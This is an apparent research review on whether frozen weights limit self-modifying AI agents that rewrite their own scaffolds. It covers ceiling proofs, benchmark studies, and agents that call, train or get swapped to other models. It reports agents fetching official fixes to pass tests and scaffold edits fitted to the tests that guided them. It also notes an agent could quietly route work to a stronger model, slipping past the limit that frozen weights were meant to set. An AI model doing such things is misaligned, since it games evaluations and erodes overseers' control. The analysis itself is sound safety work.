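Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer the most explicit argument that frozen weights still set a limit. Let V(z) be the quality of a draft z, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that round t of revision raises the expected quality by at least η_t, where η_t is positive. The gains can't add up to more than the room that was available at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V(z₀).

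With a maximum score of 1, an agent that starts at 0.3 can gain at most 0.7, so at most seven rounds can add 0.1 or more each. If the rounds continue forever, the guaranteed gains must shrink towards zero. The same reasoning applies to any lower ceiling B.

To apply this to frozen weights W and a changeable scaffold C, they make two assumptions:

- **M1:** rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of edits that the agent can reach, while W stays the same.
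- **M2:** there is a quality V*(W) that no result exceeds under any scaffold the model could construct.

Setting B = V*(W) shows that the agent eventually levels off at or below V*(W), and that only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise that ceiling. Its progress until then need not be smooth, because a rewrite may make previously unreachable results possible.

The proof is short, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra with the proof assistant Lean. The inequality requires an agent's gains to become small eventually, but not to shrink steadily as their phrase "diminishing returns" suggests. An agent could gain 0.001 in each of a hundred rounds and then 0.4 in the next.

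Their data do show levelling off. On 55 software bugs, the stronger of two models improved less with each extra round of revision, with average gains of 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029. But the loop stopped once a fix passed the bug's tests, so the later averages include more solved bugs, which had no room to improve. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next, as it did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. Drafts may need less changing as they near completion, whether or not the set of reachable edits is fixed.

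### Adding more agents

A developer might hope to get past the ceiling by running several agents and keeping the best answer. If V*(W, C_i) is the best quality that agent i can reach with its scaffold, the ceiling for the group is

max_i V*(W, C_i),

which is just the ceiling of the best agent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had conjectured that a group could sometimes beat its best member in this way, until the work in Lean turned up a counterexample. More agents may reach the ceiling sooner, but they don't raise it.

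This result is narrower than it sounds, because the ceiling is the quality of the single best output, not the share of tasks that the group can solve. Suppose one agent fixes only payment bugs, which are 40% of the total, and another fixes only search bugs, another 40%. Each produces some perfect fixes, so each already has a ceiling of 1. Keeping the better answer for each bug still raises the share of bugs fixed from 40% to 80%. That share usually matters more to a developer who wants to know what a group of agents can do.

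Keeping the best answer also requires a way to recognise it. Without a checker, the agents can vote, but a majority vote is right on every task only if fewer than half of the agents fail each one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this with 30 agents on the 55 bugs. They paired each of two Claude models (Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5) with three kinds of feedback and ran each combination five times. At least half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 bugs (42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 55%). On at least one bug, all 30 failed.

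If the agents had failed independently at the average rates for their models, there would have been about 3 tasks out of 55 that at least half of them failed. The failures clearly cluster on particular tasks, which also makes retries less useful. Part of the 42% comes from the weaker model, though. Among the 15 Sonnet agents alone, there were 8 tasks that a majority failed, and a vote was wrong about as often as an average Sonnet agent (14.5% against 14.7%). All 30 agents used models from one company, and the kind of feedback had no detectable effect, so these agents differed little apart from their model. The experiment is good evidence that running similar agents again adds little ability when they have to vote, but it doesn't test what happens when an agent gains a new tool.

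### Weaknesses of the ceiling argument

Nobody has measured V*(W) for any model, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption that it exists is also weak, because a score that can't exceed 1 always has some ceiling, which may be 1 itself. M2 is informative about a model only if V*(W) is clearly below 1. The universality results show that some scaffold exists for every task a program can do, so a ceiling below 1 has to come from limits on what the model can find and run reliably.

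The reachable set has a similar problem. An agent that can write and run code could in principle produce any tool during its first run, so a saved tool doesn't add to the set of possible results, though it makes some of them far easier to reach and more likely. A more useful definition would include only the tasks that an agent solves with reasonable probability within a fixed budget. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a similar practical measure, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. With this definition, M1 is very plausible, since a saved tool can bring more tasks within the budget, but how much scaffolds add in practice has to be measured.

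Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues contrast levelling off with an escape from diminishing returns, in which every round gains at least some fixed amount c and quality grows without bound. Escape can't happen on a score capped at 1. With c = 0.01, an agent starting at 0.3 would reach the cap within 70 rounds. Escape requires a score with no cap, such as the number of transactions a system handles per second, and the paper gives only informal reasons to expect a plateau on such scores. An agent that retrains its own weights also levels off on a score capped at 1, so levelling off by itself isn't a benefit of freezing.

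The biggest limitation for safety is that a bounded score doesn't mean bounded harm. In the 500-step example, raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.99% adds less than 0.01 to a score capped at 1, but it raises the chance of completing the task from 0.7% to 95%. If the task is breaking into a company's network, nearly all of the danger comes from that last percentage point. Harm also depends on how many copies of an agent are running and what they can access, and a score for the quality of its work measures neither.

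### When test scores stop being a guide

Learning theory also has a result about reachable sets, but it concerns whether test scores predict performance on new cases. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures the flexibility of a family of programs with a standard measure, the VC dimension. For programs that answer yes or no, this is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family has a program to match each possible pattern of answers. A good score on enough examples is good evidence of performance on new cases unless the family is very flexible, because a very flexible family can match almost any set of test answers by accident.

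Wang and colleagues consider an agent that can change the family from which it picks its answers. They assume that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. If H ranges over all the families that the agent could reach by modifying itself, then a guarantee that holds for every possible source survives if and only if

sup_H VC(H) < ∞.

If the flexibility of the families that the agent can reach has a finite limit, one sample size is enough for all of them. Otherwise, the agent can always move to a family too flexible for whatever sample size was fixed in advance. The theory then no longer rules out failure, though the agent may still succeed at a particular job.

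They also propose a rule for accepting a modification. The new version must belong to a family whose flexibility stays below a limit K chosen beforehand, and its error on separate validation data must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old version's. ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for that family, and it grows with K and shrinks with more data. Since each of the two measurements may be off by up to ε, the true error falls by at least τ. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, an agent that followed this rule made a few early changes and then stopped. Agents without the rule kept modifying themselves and got worse on new data.

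Freezing the weights does not satisfy the condition. Qiu and colleagues built a transformer with fixed weights that can compute every computable function when prompts can be any length, so its VC dimension is infinite. Limiting the size of the scaffold would satisfy the condition, because with a frozen, deterministic model and at most L tokens of editable text from a vocabulary of T, the VC dimension is at most L × log₂(T + 1). A network that the agent retrains without making it larger also stays within a finite limit, because a computer stores each weight with a fixed number of digits. The guarantee depends on whether the whole agent can keep growing, and a memory file with no maximum length is enough to break it.

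Even a finite limit can be too large to be useful. Yu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for text prompts, in which the number of test tasks needed grows in proportion to prompt length. For prompts of up to 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula requires almost 900,000 tasks to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. The second set in the Self-Harness experiments seems to have had 21 tasks.

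The bound covers the worst case, and scaffolds often do better. For example, the mathematics scaffold from Meta-Harness helped five models that weren't used in the search. But an agent whose scaffold grows with every accepted edit could be gaining real ability or only fitting itself to its tests. A developer who sees only the scores used to select those edits can't tell which.

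## How much measured capability comes from the scaffold

Researchers measure what a scaffold adds by running the same model in two or more scaffolds on the same tasks and comparing the scores. The differences range from nothing detectable to more than 30 percentage points. Most of that spread depends on how good the weaker scaffold was. The model's strength also matters, as does whether researchers tested a scaffold on the same tasks used to develop it.

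Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put such gains on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including tool use, prompting methods and scaffolding. They converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, and 55% with a better scaffold. If a model trained with eight times as much compute solves 55% without that scaffold, the scaffold is worth an eightfold increase. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than 20-fold.

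*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites this work by Davidson and colleagues and estimates that effective training compute grows over 10 times a year without such techniques and over 30 times a year with them. The techniques therefore contribute roughly a factor of three. Neither figure isolates agents with frozen weights, because some of the techniques involve fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments themselves.

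### Large effects

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models each rewrite the scaffold of one fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting scaffold had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for submitting a final answer. Each editing model had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, and could test its changes on 160 practice tasks. *Evo-Bench* then tested each final scaffold on 448 other tasks. The gains in overall score ranged from 6.2 points with Gemma-4-31B as the editor to 16.6 points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

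| Tasks | Starting scaffold | Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | Built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

The search tasks account for about 13 of the 16.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for searching the web, fetching pages and removing clutter from them, none of which the starting scaffold had. To choose the tasks, Huang and colleagues tried 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidates, dropped the tasks on which better scaffolds scored no higher, and favoured the remaining ones on which the scaffold made the most difference. This is a sensible way to compare how well models edit scaffolds, but the resulting gain overstates what a scaffold adds to a typical task. Huang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

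Most of the editing models stopped before using all 20 rounds, and several found a good scaffold early and then made it worse. This early plateau seems to reflect the limits of the editing models rather than those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's frozen weights. The two editing models tested with different time budgets both got better results with 48 hours than with 24, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which used every round, came first.

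Huang and colleagues describe the scaffolds as transferable between models, but they reran the whole search for each new model. Their test shows that the search works with other models, but not that a finished scaffold does. With GLM-5.2 as the fixed model, one editor raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

Other researchers have moved finished scaffolds to different models without changing them. In *TTHE* (2026), a scaffold evolved with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5's score on a small batch of database queries from 36% to 68%, and MiMo V2.5's from 32% to 56%. Scaffolds from *FreeEvolve* (2026) still gave an average gain of 5.3 points when the researchers ran them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. So at least some of what a search finds helps more than one model.

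*Prime Agent*, an August 2026 announcement by Karten, Zhang and Thomas at the company Prime Intellect, reports the highest score of any self-modifying scaffold discussed here. With Claude Opus 5, the agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and beat the reported baseline for human experts. Its only tool is a Python session that stays open throughout the task. Through it, the agent can search its own history, start copies of itself as helpers, and create, change or delete its own prompts, skills and memory. The score is for Opus 5 and the scaffold together, so measuring the scaffold's contribution would require Opus 5's score on the same games in a plain scaffold.

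*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with each of three models on 350 real bug reports, and ran every combination three times.

| Model | Lowest-scoring scaffold | Highest-scoring scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 |

The scaffold GenericAgent came last with all three models. Excluding it and a version that Meta-Harness evolved from it shrinks the gaps to 10.3, 4.4 and 5.6 points.

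A separate test in the same paper produced a far larger gap. GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks when it had to write each fix as a patch, a text file listing the changed lines. It solved 71.2% when it could edit the files directly and the test software generated the patch. In the first setup, 69% of the patches failed to apply because of errors such as wrong line numbers. The model could fix most of these bugs either way, but the scaffold determined whether the test software could apply its fixes.

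### Small effects

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds and, unlike most earlier comparisons, also reran the same model in the same scaffold as a control. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with many tools, while the third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the result of 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

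A larger set of 445 tasks gave tighter bounds on the differences. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The bounds for single models were looser and excluded a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

Liu and Han also found a few real effects, in different directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, probably because, unlike Claude Code, it did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23).

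Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested whether models do better in their own developers' scaffolds. The tasks were private, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. On 80 tasks, each attempted twice, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The 95% intervals are −10.0 to +7.5 and −4.4 to +6.9, so the study can't rule out moderate effects in either direction.

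The average for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from real codebases and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and treats the difference as a pattern for a new study to test.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds. The same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference came close to statistical significance. Token use differed much more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest.

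Some apparent scaffold effects come from differences in access to the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Zheng and colleagues found official fixes in the version history of many of their test environments. Deleting those fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points, as much as the largest difference Vats and Golev measured between scaffolds.

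### Why the results differ

Weaker models seem to depend more on the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives SWE-bench Verified scores for several models in both mini-SWE-agent and the developer's own scaffold. Scores in the developer's scaffold were 10.9 points higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Liu and Han's tests, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode.

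Part of this trend is arithmetic, as a short derivation in *TransHarness* (2026) shows. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent solves with its old scaffold. A new scaffold repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes. The score then changes by

Δ = (1 − p)r − pq.

Suppose a new scaffold lets an agent pass 20% of the tasks it used to fail, but makes it fail 2% of the tasks it used to pass. An agent that scored 50% before the change gains 9 points, while one that scored 95% loses almost a point. The same scaffold can therefore help a weak model a lot without helping a strong one, because the strong model has fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose.

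On Claw-SWE-Bench, moving from the worst scaffold to the best reduced failures by 40% with Qwen 3.6-flash, 27% with GLM 5.1 and 36% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the worst scaffold, the strongest model solved nearly twice as many tasks as the weakest, yet switching to the best scaffold reduced its failures by nearly as large a percentage.

When agents have to write their own scaffolds, however, stronger models gain more. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) started several models with the same 49-line scaffold and had each one solve the tasks and edit the scaffold. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points. Of their weaker relatives, GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than 2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), by contrast, other models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and its average accuracy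 on four benchmarks rose by 27.5 points from 48.8%. With the best of these scaffolds, it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. A weak model can therefore gain a lot from a good scaffold even if it is unable to write one.

The quality of the starting scaffold explains more of the spread in scaffold effects than the strength of the model does. The Evo-Bench search started without web tools, and its best result still fell slightly short of existing scaffolds built by engineers. Liu and Han compared three mature scaffolds and found mostly small differences. The Claw-SWE-Bench study includes both weak and mature scaffolds, and the gaps between them shrink by about half when the two weakest are excluded.

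A poor scaffold can hold a model back. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of input at a time, which a long coding task soon fills. One version of the scaffold passed on the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the work stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

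*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examines why an evolved scaffold improved the results of a model with 4 billion parameters. With the scaffold, the share of tasks on which the model delivered a plan rose from 59% to 88%. Its average score rose by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it delivered plans more often. On tasks where it delivered a plan both with and without the scaffold, the score rose by only 0.01 to 0.02. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, reached a similar view after evolving scaffolds for three models in eight programming languages. They describe the scaffold as compensating for gaps between what a model can do and what it does.

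A scaffold that already performs well may still have room to improve. In *Dream-RSI* (2026), a search with Claude Opus 4.8 raised a scaffold's score on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5%, slightly below Claude Code's 75%, to 80.9%. But the final score was measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the search.

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less for coding, which models have practised heavily, than for unfamiliar work. *EvoIn* (2026) cites a result by Starace in which the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. But on the office tasks in Evo-Bench, which are not coding either, the best editing model raised scores by only about 3 points. When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a set of spreadsheet tasks, its scores differed by at most 2 points between scaffolds. It is more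 useful to ask whether the old scaffold lacked something the task requires, such as a way to search the web, than whether the task is coding.

### How much carries over to new tasks

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested whether evolved scaffolds help only on the tasks used to build them. They evolved scaffolds on one benchmark and ran them unchanged on others. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which guided the search, and 2.2 on the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, which the search never used. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.0 and 1.8 points, respectively. The gains on SWE-bench Verified were smaller partly because both models started higher there, at 76.8% and 82.0%, and had less room to improve.

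The legal and office tasks give a cleaner comparison because all the scaffolds started from the same point and ran on the same model, Opus 4.8.

| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Average of three unseen benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

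The unrestricted search gained the most on the tasks used in the search but almost nothing on unseen tasks, and it more than doubled the tokens used. RRSI limits the number of edits in each proposal and lowers that limit as the search goes on. A separate model reads each proposal and rejects any that mention particular test cases. RRSI also rejects edits whose extra cost is too high for their gain, and marks for removal any parts of the scaffold that have stopped helping. It gained less than the unrestricted search on the tasks used in the search but much more on the unseen ones, with the largest improvement, 4.7 points, on the JobBench benchmark. On the unseen benchmarks, four rival methods finished between 1.7 points below the starting scaffold and about 1 point above it.

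Extra tokens can also account for part of a gain. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a scaffold's measured improvement into fitting to the test tasks, spending more computation on each task, and a remainder that might be generally useful. In many settings, a large share came from the first two. An agent that doubles its score by making several attempts at each task has become more effective, but its developer could have gotten much of that improvement without self-modification.

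A growing scaffold can also make an agent worse at tasks it used to do well. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave agents growing collections of tools, written procedures ("skills") and specialist helper agents, without changing the model. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% with added tools, 13.8% with added skills and 46.4% with added helper agents, even though everything those tasks required was still available.

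Extra tools helped on a set of business tasks, where an agent with the full catalogue solved 30.2%, compared with 26.0% when it had only the tools each task was known to need. Letting agents learn from experience raised the share solved to as much as 38.6%, but most of the learning methods brought no improvement on a second set of tasks. Ke and colleagues expanded the collections themselves, so an agent that chose its own tools and deleted the useless ones might lose less performance. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a self-modifying agent becomes steadily more capable just by accumulating things.

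### What changing the weights adds

*SIA* offers some of the most direct evidence that freezing a model's weights limits its capability, because retraining produced gains beyond those from scaffold edits. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b had to pick the right charge from 191 possibilities based on descriptions of Chinese criminal cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first edited the scaffold while the weights stayed fixed, and accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% before levelling off. The system then switched to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and accuracy rose to 70.1%. Combining scaffold edits with weight changes also beat scaffold edits alone on two other tasks, speeding up code for graphics chips and removing noise from genetic data.

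It is less clear how much of the extra 20 points would have been impossible with frozen weights. Sonnet 4.6 stopped finding improvements at 50%, but a stronger editor might have found more. The training also rewarded gpt-oss-120b for scripts that did well on the test cases themselves, so part of the gain may not carry over to new cases. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues predict that the frozen model limits how much scaffold changes can help. This result is consistent with their prediction but doesn't show where the limit is.

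The scaffold-only stage also involved training. Its edits led to an ordinary statistical classifier, which learns from labelled cases which character sequences go with which charge. The language model's weights were frozen, but the scaffold now contained a second, much simpler model that did the classifying.

Retraining can also undo the benefit of a good scaffold. *EvoIn* cites an experiment in which a weaker model was trained on a stronger model's successful runs while using a scaffold that had evolved around the weaker model. Its performance fell on all seven tasks, by 4 to 30 points, because the stronger model's way of planning did not suit that scaffold. Changing the weights can produce results that scaffold edits may not, but it doesn't reliably improve an agent.

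### What the numbers imply about dangerous capabilities

Nearly all of these experiments measured ordinary work. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks included six on computer security, but each scaffold succeeded in only one or two of its 12 attempts at them, too few successes to compare the scaffolds. The closest evidence comes from *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which evolved scaffolds for defensive security work. On the SEC-bench benchmark, a scaffold built for Gemma-4-31B raised Gemma's success rate by 32.2 points. A scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2.

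This matters for attack as well as defence, because both require understanding how a flaw works. But we can't infer from it how much a scaffold would add to a real attack, which may take many more steps and face people who respond to it. There is even less evidence about other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, because none of these studies tested them.

The results suggest that if a strong model already has a decent scaffold, one more rewrite will usually change its coding scores by a few points. They don't establish a limit on what scaffolds can do, because Liu and Han compared three products designed for general use, whose engineers weren't searching for the scaffold that would make one particular model as dangerous as possible.

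The weak transfer between benchmarks isn't very reassuring either. Someone who wants an agent to break into one company's network doesn't need a scaffold that also works elsewhere. For that attacker, the 14.1 points that Gemini 3.5 Flash gained on the tasks used in the search are a better guide than the 2.2 points it gained on new ones. But an attacker needs a way to score attempts and can't practise on the real target as freely as on a benchmark.

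Average scores can also hide differences in which tasks an agent solves. Two scaffolds with the same score often solve different tasks, and so do two runs of one scaffold. A single failure at a dangerous task in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the agent would fail again. Arjmandi found that 22 of the 81 runs stopped by a time limit had already produced a working fix, so even a run recorded as unfinished may have succeeded.

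Cost per solved task matters as much as the success rate. If two scaffolds have the same success rate but one uses a fortieth of the tokens per solved task, an attacker with a fixed budget could solve about 40 times as many tasks with it.

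## Agents that train, replace or call other models

Freezing an agent's weights keeps only that one model unchanged. In most of the experiments above, researchers also chose which models the scaffold could call, so the agent's access to other weights stayed fixed too. An agent with a network connection and a budget may have much wider access. Even if its own weights stay frozen, its results can come to depend on different weights in four ways: the scaffold can call a stronger model, the provider can put a new model behind the same interface, the agent can train another model and give it work, or a developer can train the next version on the agent's records.

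### Calling a stronger model

The web shop's agent could write a tool that sends a failing patch to a stronger model over the internet and returns a corrected one. It would need a network connection, an access key with credit on it, and permission to edit its tools. The file containing W wouldn't change, and the most unusual entry in the log may be a new tool for reviewing patches.

Some scaffolds make the choice of model directly editable. *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, divides an agent's configuration into nine areas. One area sets which model does the main work, which judges results, and which takes over if another fails. The system's automatic editor changed all nine areas, but most often the tools and the text shown to the model.

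The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on an additional model, o1, to diagnose failures, and Meta-Harness relied on Opus 4.6 to write scaffolds. The researchers chose these models, so the two systems show that using an additional model works, but not how often an agent would add one without being asked.

A second model also undermines the argument for an eventual ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assumed that no scaffold built around W could produce anything better than V*(W). But if the scaffold may call another model, W₂, it can pass on the whole task and return the answer unchanged. The best reachable quality is then at least

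max(V*(W), V*(W₂)),

so V*(W) is no longer an upper limit. The agent need not hand over everything, either. If the shop's agent fixes 40% of its bugs alone and a stronger model can fix half of the rest, forwarding only the failures raises the total to 70%.

### A new model behind the same interface

An agent can also get a new model without doing anything. A developer who rents a model sends requests to a model name, and the provider decides which weights that name refers to. Only the provider needs access to the weights to switch them, so the developer may still believe that the model is frozen.

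Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured the effect of one such update in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, the share of answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A scaffold that removed those marks would have avoided most of this drop, while one that ran the answers unchanged would have failed on most problems.

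Self-modification may make an agent more sensitive to updates to its underlying model, because its scaffold was selected to work well with the old version. One security scaffold in *Reinforcement Building* helped one model and made another worse. Successive versions of one model are probably more alike than those two, but the developer still can't assume that a scaffold edit will keep helping after an update.

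Many providers offer dated versions that they promise not to retrain, though they eventually withdraw them. The developer can't inspect the weights, so has to rely on that promise or test for changes. If an update alters the answers to 1% of prompts, a random set of 300 test prompts will miss it with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. This assumes that the old model would have repeated its answers exactly, but hosted models often don't, even at temperature zero. A change in the answers also doesn't prove that the weights changed, since the provider may have altered its own instructions or the software that runs the model.

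### Training another model

An agent does not need permission to change W in order to train a helper. It needs a model whose weights it can copy (or a service that fine-tunes models for customers), some computing power, and a way to test the result.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can do much of the work of training itself just by writing text. In the paper's method, SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. Ordinary training software fine-tunes the model on the list, and the researchers then ask the model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to more correct answers.

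The table gives the percentage of questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and Qwen's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

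SEAL changes the weights of the model that writes the training data, so it isn't an agent with frozen weights. The GPT-4.1 row comes closer, because GPT-4.1 stayed the same while it wrote training text for Qwen, a smaller model. Qwen then scored 12.8 points higher than it did after training on the passage alone. An agent could do this for a copy of a downloadable model and then edit its scaffold to send questions to the copy. But with 200 passages, GPT-4.1's text no longer had an advantage over Qwen's own, so a stronger model doesn't always write better training data.

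In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters was given visual puzzles and chose training settings for them, such as the learning rate and how to vary the examples. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before it had learned to choose the settings. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with well-chosen settings.

Testing one piece of self-written training data took 30 to 45 seconds. The main experiment required 500 tests (two rounds of 50 passages, with five candidates per passage), which would take only four to six hours if run one after another.

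When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on a sequence of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell but did not collapse. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, is a serious problem for an agent that keeps retraining its only model. An agent with frozen weights can avoid it by training a separate helper for each job and discarding any that get worse, while W keeps its old skills. Freezing W can therefore make this route more dependable.

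### How well agents do the optimisation work

Part of training a helper model, or helping a developer train a successor, is making the training code run faster. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, did this for Gemini, the models it was built on. The Gemini models' weights stayed frozen while they proposed changes to programs, and automatic tests scored the results to select which versions to build on. One program set how large matrix multiplications were split into blocks for Google's chips. The evolved version made these operations 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

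Those two figures imply that the operations took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding them up could not have saved more than that. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that the feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next took months. The Gemini models' weights stayed fixed while the models were used to speed up the training of their successors.

Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimisation tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, when success is easy to check, recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this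 length doubles about every 3.6 months.

Another pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a task very close to the one an agent would face here. People had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from one of two models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because people did part of the work, the result measures how much the newer model helps them, not what it would do alone.

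Models are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The newest models still did better than those of a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on research work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal notes that METR's task lengths are also uncertain because most of the human completion times are estimates.

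Speeding up a given training script is a checkable task, so METR's stronger results apply to it fairly directly. Deciding which helper model to train takes more judgement, but a self-modifying agent with a trusted evaluator can avoid some of it by training several and keeping the one with the best score.

The larger question is how much today's models speed up the development of their successors, since freezing a model after its release doesn't stop it from contributing to the next one. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic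 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. People also direct much of this research, and it would continue at some speed without self-modifying agents.

### Records that become training data

An agent produces records just by doing its work, and a developer with access to the model's weights can train a new version of the model on them. If the model is rented, the records may already be on the provider's computers, and the contract determines whether the provider is allowed to train on them.

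HarnessX stores the records of each run and uses them both to edit the scaffold and to train the model with reinforcement learning. The model can learn strategies that earlier scaffolds supplied, and the scaffold then evolves around the retrained model. Adding this training raised performance by a further 4.7% compared with evolving the scaffold alone. The component that turns runs into training records is one of the scaffold's nine editable areas, so an edit there can change what the next model learns.

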